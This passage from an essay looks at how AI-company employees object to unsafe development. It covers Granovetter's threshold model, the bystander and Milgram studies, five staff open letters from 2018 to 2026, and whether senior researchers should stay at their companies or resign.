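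In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) defined a person's *threshold* as the number of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining in start to exceed the costs. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but the model fits any yes-or-no choice that gets safer as more people make it. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

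Suppose six employees of an AI company can all see who has signed a letter. Their thresholds here are invented:

| Employee | Signatures they want to see first |
|---|---|
| Chief scientist | 0 |
| Safety researcher | 1 |
| Engineer with savings | 2 |
| Product manager | 3 |
| Recent recruit | 4 |
| Engineer on a work visa | 5 |

The chief scientist signs without waiting for anyone. The safety researcher signs after seeing one signature, the first engineer after seeing two, and so on until all six have signed. If the safety researcher takes on a large mortgage and wants to see two signatures instead of one, the letter ends with only the chief scientist's signature, because everyone else is waiting for at least one more. This happens even though the average threshold rises only from 2.5 to about 2.7.

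Granovetter's own example has 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, and changing one person's threshold from 1 to 2 reduces the riot from 100 people to one. In general, if *r(t)* is the proportion who have joined by step *t*, and *F(x)* is the proportion whose threshold is *x* or less, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops when the two sides no longer differ from *r(t)*. An outsider who saw one signature on the second letter would probably conclude that the other five employees didn't care, and would be wrong.

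The model also suggests that a person's leverage should include the signatures they bring in. In the first version, the chief scientist's signature brings in five others and the visa holder's brings in none, although both add one name. This is a further reason to expect people with little to lose to go first. In the second version, the safety researcher has the most to contribute. If they sign with only one companion instead of the two they wanted, the engineer with savings follows at once, so they bear the extra risk only briefly.

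Real people don't follow fixed thresholds this strictly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) replaces the fixed threshold with a probability of joining that rises as participation approaches the person's threshold. In one version, a person whose threshold is ten percentage points above the current level has about a 12% chance of joining anyway at each step. This small amount of randomness made the outcome much less sensitive to gaps between thresholds, especially in large groups. So a gap that would stop a letter in a team of six might not stop it in a company of thousands.

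Organisers can also collect signatures privately and publish them all at once, so nobody has to object alone in public. Letting people sign anonymously makes them more willing to sign when few others have, but readers then can't tell whether a signer is a chief scientist or an intern.

### What people do when others refuse, or when they can't see them

Seeing others refuse can make people more likely to refuse, even when no job is at stake. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks to a man in another room. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) brings together the results of 21 versions of the experiment. In the basic version, 25 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In another, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 real volunteers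 continued to the maximum when the experimenter urged them to.

The volunteers had no salary or visa to lose, so the actors can't have helped by reducing the risk of being fired. The actors presumably showed them that refusing was possible, and perhaps that it was right. An open letter may do the same for an employee who has privately wondered whether their worry is foolish.

In a less encouraging version, the volunteer only read out the questions while somebody else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. Most jobs at an AI company are more like reading out the questions, since few employees personally release a model. The samples are small, and Haslam and colleagues note that archival research has found troubling differences between Milgram's published accounts and what happened in the laboratory.

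In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), each student sat alone in a room, unable to see what others were doing, and heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four were. Darley and Latané called the likely explanation *diffusion of responsibility*, in which the duty to help and the potential blame seem to be spread over the group, and each person can assume that somebody else is already helping. The students who did nothing weren't indifferent, since many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right.

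If five listeners each have a 31% chance of reporting, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. That is almost the same as for one person alone, so the four extra listeners don't make a report more likely. They also delay help. After 45 seconds, a victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of having received help, while a victim with five listeners had no chance. By analogy, the head of security may hear about a fault no sooner when fifty engineers know about it than when only one does.

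The largest and smallest groups had only 13 students each, but the main finding has held up fairly well. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe a 1981 review of 56 comparisons, in 48 of which people helped more often when they were alone. They also describe later experiments in which the effect depended on who else was present. For example, women watching footage of a man attacking a woman said they would be more likely to step in if they were with other women. Employees of rival AI companies may similarly be more willing to act if they think of one another as colleagues in the same profession.

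A public letter removes one cause of diffusion of responsibility, because everyone can see who has acted. But it can also create another, because someone who has signed a general statement with a thousand others may feel they have done their part, even though nobody has yet reported a specific fault in their own team's sandbox.

### Two letters that got what they asked for

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and to promise never to build technology for war. Several employees resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The signers were only about 4% of the workforce at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Maven was a small contract by Google's standards, so the company lost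 fairly little money by giving it up.

The victory didn't last. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite a protest letter that eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

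*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives some reasons for the change. Layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining position, and several rivals had accepted similar terms. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said that Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In Granovetter's terms, closing a mailing list can stop a letter without threatening anyone, because employees who would sign if others did can no longer see whether others have. Many staff didn't know about the 2026 letter.

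Reversals like this seem to be common. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 disputes in which people made demands of those who build or use AI, and found that successes were often partial or reversible. They advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after a first win. That is hard to do by letter, since most of the 2018 signatories had presumably moved on by 2025.

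The OpenAI letter of November 2023 worked faster. The board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday. By the following week more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter telling the board to reinstate him and resign, and warning that they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member who had helped dismiss Altman. Altman returned within a week, and most of the board left.

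Conditions were unusually favourable to the signers. Microsoft's offer had removed most of the risk of losing their jobs, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff. Many also had a financial motive, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. Once nine in ten colleagues had signed, refusing was riskier than signing because it made a person stand out, and some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressure to join.

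The most powerful letter AI staff have written shows how much leverage they have when nearly all of them want the same thing. The letter was not an objection to unsafe development, so it does not show that they would use that leverage for safety.

### Two letters that mostly didn't

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" appeared in June 2024 with only 13 signers, 11 current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

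- not to enforce agreements that stop people from criticising the company over risks
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, as one would expect if personal risk influenced that decision.

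OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and pointed to its existing hotline for concerns. No frontier company seems to have accepted all four commitments. The last was probably the hardest to accept, since it would let staff decide when the company's own channels had failed. California law now requires parts of the second from the largest developers, though the letter was only one of several influences on legislators. The letter had few signers, and it carried weight more because of what some of them had seen and given up than because of how many signed.

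The Pentagon dispute of early 2026 produced a much larger letter. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. In "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of those two companies asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing. The signers argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand." Their argument resembles Granovetter's model, with companies in place of rioters.

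The letter gained signatures quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signers from Google and 40 from OpenAI on the evening of 26 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The total was nearly 900 by 10 March, when Nolan wrote about the letter, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at nearly 1,000. The organisers said they had verified the signatures, but they let signers withhold their names.

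Google and OpenAI still made deals with the Pentagon, OpenAI within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks and Google in the spring. Meanwhile, the government punished Anthropic for refusing by cancelling its contracts and labelling it a "supply-chain risk", which gave the other companies a strong reason not to refuse.

The protest may still have had some effect. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. A legal researcher told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include a guarantee, missing from Google's, against some domestic surveillance. But by then customers were boycotting ChatGPT and OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, had resigned, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

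The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reports that more than 100 Google employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. Dean later joined more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI in a court brief supporting Anthropic, though that didn't stop Google's deal either. A brief needs far fewer names than a petition because a judge has to consider its argument however many people sign it.

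### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest safety letter by AI staff is "Pacing the Frontier", which followed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), posted a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication. It has 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The total had passed 1,200 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August.

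| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share of the list | Anonymous | Signers as a share of LinkedIn headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 128 (24%) | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 58 (18%) | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 67 (35%) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | 11 (18%) | not available |
| Others | 18 | 2% | 3 (17%) | not available |

Andrew Trask took the headcounts from LinkedIn on the same day: 5,567 for Anthropic, 10,473 for OpenAI and 10,219 for Google DeepMind. They are rough, because anyone can list an employer there. If OpenAI had 5,000 staff, the share of its staff who signed would be 6.6%, about twice the figure in the table. Google's share is even harder to interpret, because some of its signers work outside DeepMind. It seems safe to say that Anthropic's staff signed at the highest rate and that at least nine in ten employees of each company hadn't signed on the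 first day. Granovetter's warning also applies to those who hadn't signed. Some disagreed with the letter, but others may not have heard of it or may have been waiting.

The signers were unusually senior. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of its co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Three of the seven named signers of "A Right to Warn" also signed: Neel Nanda at Google, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler at Anthropic. Signing that unpopular letter in 2024 evidently didn't shut these well-known researchers out of the industry.

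Google's signers were about twice as likely as OpenAI's to withhold their names. OpenAI's public endorsement of the statement may have made it safer to sign there, but endorsement can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic endorsed it too and its signers withheld their names more often than Meta's did. Some people may have signed before they knew what their employer thought. Others may have worried about future employers, strangers online, or a government that decides whether they can stay in the country.

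### Is it dissent if the chief executive signs?

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An employee who signs beneath the chief executive's name is hardly defying the company, and might even please a manager.

The statement's signers say that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, so they want US support for an international effort. The statement doesn't object to anything a particular company does. For most signers at Anthropic and OpenAI, signing it looks more like lobbying alongside their employer than dissent.

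Some signers went further in the 70 public comments attached to the list. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". These comments are clearly dissent, and the signers gave their names. Other comments were much milder, so people evidently meant very different things by signing. Dylan Moore of OpenAI, for example, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced.

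A cynical reading is that the letter suits the executives, because it makes the pace of AI the government's problem and they can keep racing until the government acts. The counterargument is that the competition is real, and a company that slowed down alone might lose its place to a less careful one. Both could be true, but companies can do some things without waiting for the government. The letter doesn't ask them to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, though John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment that he would like them to.

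What the letter can change matters more than whether it counts as dissent. A chief executive's signature puts little extra pressure on that executive's own company, but it probably adds a good deal in Congress, where legislators might otherwise assume that the industry opposes any slowdown. The letter therefore has more leverage over governments than a staff revolt would, and less over employers. So signing it doesn't fulfil an employee's duty to object to an unsafe test at their own workplace. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had all signed the letter, but their dispute with the company was about something else.

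The endorsements may be most useful later, if a verified international slowdown becomes possible and a company hesitates to join. Its staff can then point out that their own leaders asked for one.

### The five letters compared

| Letter | Main demand | Signers | Names | Company reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Leave a military project and never build technology for war | More than 3,000 Google staff | Circulated inside Google | Gave way | Contract lapsed; Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
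| OpenAI staff, 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | More than 700, including top executives | Mostly public | The board gave way | Altman returned within a week |
| "A Right to Warn", 2024 | Protect staff who warn about risks | 13, mostly former staff | Six anonymous | Polite, without accepting the full demand | Some similar protections later |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Refuse two military uses of AI | Nearly 1,000 from Google and OpenAI | Anonymity allowed | Both companies made deals | OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts of its deal |
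| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Government help in preparing to pace AI | 1,134 on the first day, including a chief executive | 24% anonymous | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | No slowdown required; a wider public debate |

The number of signers predicts a letter's result poorly. "We Will Not Be Divided" had more signers than the letter that got Altman reinstated, but they were a far smaller share of the staff at their two companies and did not collectively threaten to leave. How much the employer would lose by agreeing seems to matter more. Google could give up Maven with little loss in 2018, whereas refusing the Pentagon in 2026 risked the treatment that Anthropic had received. Five letters are too few to prove this, and they exclude any letter whose demands an employer quietly met before publication.

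### A stronger demand or more names

The people who draft a letter usually have to choose between asking for more and attracting more signers. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thinks the drafters of "Pacing the Frontier" gave up too much. Soares was glad that the statement existed and praised its clear request for help, but went through it clause by clause and called it "softpedaling":

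- It opens by saying that a dramatically better future is possible but "not guaranteed". Soares says experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately.
- "Emerging risks" could mean models that break out of a test, or machines that replace humanity. Readers can take it as the first while signers mean the second.
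- "Security measures" and "oversight" make the problem sound manageable by ordinary methods. Soares doesn't think they would hold back a superintelligent system that was improving itself.

Soares would have preferred to say that society may need the option to *stop* before automated AI research gets out of control.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes these criticisms and agrees with several of them, including that the stronger sentence would have been better. But Mowshowitz defends the drafters' choice, arguing that the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signers and that they got about as much support as anyone could have for a statement this strong. The drafters asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and left the worst dangers unnamed. This deliberate ambiguity, which Soares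 objects to, let people sign without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is or whether the time to act has come.

Mowshowitz is probably right about the signatures. Several signers said in their comments that they were unsure about pacing itself. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Sawyer probably would not have signed Soares's version.

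It's still unclear whether the extra names were worth the weaker demand. Suppose, for illustration, that the mild letter has a 10% chance of persuading the government to make a change that reduces the danger by 2%, while a stronger letter with a fifth of the signers has a 1% chance of bringing about one that reduces it by 30%. The expected reductions are 0.2% and 0.3%, so the stronger letter is better. If its chance of success were half as high, the mild letter would be better. Nobody can estimate these chances to within a factor of two, so both sides are relying on political judgement.

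Readers of Mowshowitz's post also disagreed about the politics. One argued that staff letters work when they pressure management, as in 2023, and that this one would fail because it was meant to change the policy of a government that doesn't want to share control over AI. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because they give officials political cover to act. The Maven and OpenAI letters support the first reader's point about management. The second reader's claim is harder to test because an official who uses a letter as cover may have wanted to act anyway.

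A stronger demand doesn't always mean fewer signatures. In 2023, OpenAI staff made the most drastic demand of the five letters, and the largest share of employees signed theirs, because most of them already wanted Altman back. If few staff now want to stop AI development, softer wording can hide that without changing it. Evidence might persuade more of them, and so might a mild letter, by showing worried employees how many colleagues share their concern. Organisers could also offer a basic statement with a stronger clause that people may sign separately, so that cautious signers don't hold back the rest. Anyone who wants to try this could first ask the 867 people on the public list from "Pacing the Frontier".

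## Senior staff: objecting from inside or leaving

For a senior employee, deciding whether to stay at the company is much harder than signing a letter. In the autumn of 2026, several well-placed people at Anthropic and OpenAI with similar worries reached different decisions and explained them publicly.

### Five people's choices

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years of researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic's staff, unlike OpenAI's, understood how much was at stake but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

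Two senior colleagues who stayed confirmed parts of this. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

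Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August and was about to join METR, an outside evaluator, when writing *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to neglect safety and that the public can't respond to dangers it can't see.

David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI product launches, left the company after three and a half years. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI firms aren't being "nearly careful enough" (quoted in The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He also told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

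Coxon was probably the least senior of the five, but his objection spread the furthest. His post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

### What senior staff can change, and what they would lose

Founders and chief executives have the most authority. A chief executive who thinks a model is dangerous can hold it back rather than object to it, at least until the board or the investors intervene. But bad news reaches them only through several layers of management, and people reasonably discount a warning from someone who calls a technology deadly and keeps building it. Coxon felt he had to insist that his colleagues' fears were "not a marketing stunt".

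Research leads are closer to the evidence, and a company would struggle to replace them halfway through a project. Heads of safety see a lot of the bad news but may control little more than the wording of a report. That still gives them some leverage, because customers and officials rely on the report and a head of safety can refuse to write it.

If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, the people with the most leverage are also the most concerned, so few of them can say they saw no reason to object. But in November, Mills (2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported in *Scoop: Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* that several employees of frontier companies thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Marks may have been thinking of senior researchers rather than executives. An executive can also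 fear extinction in general and still underrate the faults of the model that is about to ship. An anonymous survey of staff by grade would help settle whether concern rises with seniority.

Senior staff often have a great deal of money at stake, though less than it first appears. Anthropic went public on 18 November at $83 a share. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the shares closed that Friday at $88.30 and that insiders hold billions of shares they can't sell yet. People who resign generally keep their vested shares, even if they have to wait to sell them. At $88.30, a hypothetical research lead with 200,000 vested shares and 100,000 unvested ones would forfeit $8.8 million by resigning and keep $17.7 million. If a critical resignation letter then permanently lowered the price by 5%, the lead would lose another $0.9 million. Those are large losses,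 but the lead would still be rich, and would suffer far less than an engineer who had to leave the country.

Before the listing, staff were less sure what their shares would be worth, but many didn't rely entirely on them. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* notes that some employees had already sold part of their holdings privately. Coxon gave up more than most because he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

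An objector has more leverage in the months before a company lists its shares, but also more to lose. A company seeking investors has to describe its risks to them, and a senior scientist who publicly disputes that description could do real damage. OpenAI was still preparing its own listing when Nolan wrote, so its senior staff may have more influence now than they will a year after the listing.

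### The case for staying

A senior person who stays can influence decisions and knows what is happening. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, wants safety-minded staff to leave, but he grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped. They fear that if they stop, less conscientious people will take over, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

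OpenAI offers one fairly good test of how much influence insiders have. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which was meant to work out how to keep very powerful AI under control. The team got around 1–2%, at most a tenth of the promised amount, according to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker. One of the team's two leaders was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company. If he couldn't get the promised computing power, an ordinary head of safety would probably do no better.

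Sutskever and the other leader, Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI disbanded the team that month and broke up another in October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI, about 16 remained by August.

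People who favour staying can point out that the teams disappeared after their leaders left. People who favour leaving can answer that the superalignment team was short of computing power while its leaders were still there. The second point seems to be stronger evidence about influence, because it concerns what the leaders achieved before they left. But nobody knows whether OpenAI would have been more careful if they had stayed.

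Former staff tend to describe losing trust in their companies' leaders. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They had known about the dangers when they joined, but their leaders listened carefully, promised improvements and didn't make them. These interviews can't show how common such broken promises are, because staff whose managers acted on their concerns are more likely to have stayed.

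### The case for leaving

Whether leaving helps depends on the work the company loses. Someone like Coxon makes its models more powerful, while a safety researcher checks them. So a capabilities lead who believes the work is dangerous has a much simpler case for leaving than a head of safety does. The lead is also helping to create the danger, and wanting to keep a salary is a weaker excuse for that than for failing to speak up.

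In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety staff should leave too. He says their efforts aren't slowing the race enough, partly because safety work can conflict with the companies' main aim of releasing the next model. He addresses researchers he trained and says he isn't judging those who stay. He has an interest in the outcome, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit them. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. But that funding also makes leaving less risky, because safety researchers with a job to go to lose much less by resigning.

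People who have left can speak more freely. In his 2024 farewell message, Brundage avoided singling out OpenAI. Five months later he accused the company by name of rewriting the history of its approach to safety, as Fortune (2025) reported.

A resignation can also be evidence in itself. Lawfare argued after the 2024 departures that people who sincerely thought AI was a grave danger would give up perhaps their best chance to make it safer only if they believed OpenAI had stopped supporting that work. It acknowledged that they might be insincere, or that the company might have found the danger smaller than people feared. People also resign because they are exhausted or have a better offer, so a resignation is stronger evidence when the person gives up a lot and says exactly why.

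Resignation letters often give outsiders little to investigate. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote on leaving in February 2026 that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and Futurism complained that the letter contained almost no specifics. A commentator for Fortune (2026) made the same complaint about Coxon, who named no project that a regulator could shut down. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but expected the race to force it to. That expectation is a legitimate reason to resign, but outsiders can't investigate it.

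Robinson's objection was easier to assess. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach of releasing systems and fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures" whose scale grows as the systems become more capable. He used the Hugging Face break-in as an example. A reader can check whether the failures are getting worse, and OpenAI can answer by showing that they aren't.

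It is hard to say how much Coxon's resignation achieved. Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, partly because chief executives called for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had supported slowing down before Coxon's post appeared. Timing also helped. Earlier departures, including Leike's, came before most Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026, according to another article in Fortune (2026). The next person to resign can't count on an audience of that size. By November Coxon felt he was "still shouting into the wind", as he told an audience at Stanford, and he thought protest aimed at companies worked less well than national political organising (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*).

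Coxon also said that the companies only pay lip service to slowing down, to prevent a "mass exodus" of staff. If he is right, they fear many people leaving at once, and people who leave one at a time don't pose that threat. Kokotajlo said that the 2024 departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". A research lead who has decided to leave could first find out who else would go, and tell the company what would make them all stay. One Anthropic researcher wrote in 2025 that they would probably quit if large numbers of people at other companies felt the same way. Others may be waiting for the same thing without saying so.

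### Is a careful company at the frontier better than none?

The companies' best argument for senior staff to stay is the same one they use to justify their own existence. If rivals will build very powerful AI anyway, it may be better for a careful company to be among the first. Such a company can test safety methods on the most capable models, show that precautions are practical, and advise governments from experience. Executives at both companies also hope that more powerful models will help make later ones safe, an approach that only a company with such models can try.

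Whether this works depends on how much the careful company speeds up the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster is 20% without the company. If the company joins and wins, its care reduces that chance by 5 percentage points. But an extra competitor leaves everyone less time for safety work, which adds 2 points whoever wins. Joining then reduces the risk only if the company has more than a 40% chance of winning. If its care is worth only 2 points, joining can't reduce the risk at all. This calculation leaves out the company's influence on rivals and legislators, which could matter more than winning.

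Bengio rejects the argument altogether. He says that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally, and he thinks the evidence shows that none of them is ready to build it safely. The first point doesn't refute the argument, because one of the companies could be right about itself, but it does mean that employees shouldn't accept the argument merely because everyone around them believes it. Coxon told Axios that at Anthropic there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped to justify pushing ahead.

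Anthropic's history shows that leaving can also speed up a race. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic. TelecomLive's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on leaving Sam Altman and OpenAI* reports an interview in which Amodei said he saw no point in arguing with a person he didn't trust and whose vision he didn't share. Founding Anthropic gave the group the authority to run a company as they thought right, but it also created another frontier company. Senior people who leave to start a competitor haven't withdrawn their labour from the race, whatever else they have achieved.

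### What should change a person's mind

Anyone who stays to have influence should be able to name something their influence has changed. The best evidence would be a decision that slowed the company down or cost it money, and that it wouldn't have made without them. Possible examples include the steps both companies took to pause training after the incidents of the summer. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Outsiders can't tell whether staff objections led to these decisions, but an insider may know. However, OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

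The case for leaving is stronger if managers have stopped inviting the person to the meetings where they decide on releases, since the case for staying rests mostly on access. It is also stronger if colleagues who left were replaced by people who were just as careful, because the person then has less reason to fear a careless successor. The clearest reason to leave is that the company cites the person's name or reports to reassure the public about something the person doesn't believe. A head of safety in that position should refuse to sign, and if the company goes ahead and keeps using their reputation, they should leave and explain why.

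Becoming an evaluator, as Benton did, suits someone who thinks the main problem is that people outside the companies know too little about what happens inside them. An evaluator has no say in a company's decisions but may still see inside it, and has more freedom than an employee to report what they find. However, companies mostly decide what evaluators may see, so the move is less useful if access is poor.

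Senior staff are likely to overrate their own usefulness. Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. Those who stay can always think that their presence will make a difference to the next decision. Setting a date to review whether staying is useful helps, and so does showing the evidence to a friend who has no shares in the company.

### What someone who stays owes

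A senior employee who stays because they hope to make the company safer should at least decide in advance what would make them stop, as Saunders recommends. The limit needs to be specific enough that they would notice if the company crossed it. "I won't approve another training run until someone monitors all of them" is much better than "I'll leave if we stop taking safety seriously", which is nearly useless because standards can slip a little each month. The limit has more leverage if several research leads share it and if executives hear about it in advance, since the company can then avoid crossing it.

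People disagree more about whether those who stay should also say publicly what they think. Safety researchers argued about this online in 2025. One, at Google DeepMind, thought that public calls for a halt would either go unnoticed or annoy the employer and reduce the researcher's influence, and that a well-argued internal memo would do more good. This researcher also doubted that even 50 people at the companies would publicly ask governments to stop everyone, including their own employer. Critics replied that officials look to company scientists for signs of danger and are reassured when they seem cheerful. They argued that a dozen respected people at one company could change what others felt able to say, and that an employer that punished a passing remark of that kind would be worth leaving. Some participants disagreed that development should stop, so they had no duty to call for a halt.

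Events since then favour the critics, though not decisively. More than 1,300 employees, including some executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", but it asked for much less than a halt. Hubinger and Marks went further, and Hubinger was apparently still leading alignment work at Anthropic in November. But what they said was close to what their own chief executive had said. Public criticism of a particular Anthropic decision by someone equally senior would be a better test of how much the company tolerates.

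Senior staff have more reason to speak publicly if companies keep their best models to themselves. Mills reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released, and that some want to keep future ones internal. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Outsiders also can't test an internal model or object to how the company uses it unless someone inside describes the danger. Mills's sources did this anonymously, which protected them, but readers can't tell how senior they were. A financially secure research lead who says the same thing by name gives the public better evidence at a bearable risk.

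The clearest duty of senior staff is to protect their junior colleagues, who have more to lose. When Hubinger and Marks confirmed parts of Coxon's account, they made it much harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled newcomer. A manager can help in a similar way before anyone resigns, by presenting an engineer's warning to executives as the manager's own, or by signing first so that others don't have to. Managers can also insist on seeing the evidence before the company dismisses someone who has raised concerns. Sometimes it will show real misconduct, which the manager shouldn't defend. Timing also matters. When a research leader praised the three researchers OpenAI fired in October, it was too late to protect their jobs.

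## Researchers with secure funding outside the companies

A tenured professor can call a frontier company reckless and still have the same job and salary the next month. The public also seems inclined to listen. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to develop safeguards for AI. The survey came from Fathom, an organisation that promotes outside verification, so the figure may be too high.

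The professor in the invented example ranked first because of two guesses, that an outsider has some leverage and that the professor would risk almost nothing by objecting. Outsiders' leverage depends on what they do with their freedom, and their risk depends on who pays for their work.

### What outsiders can do that staff can't

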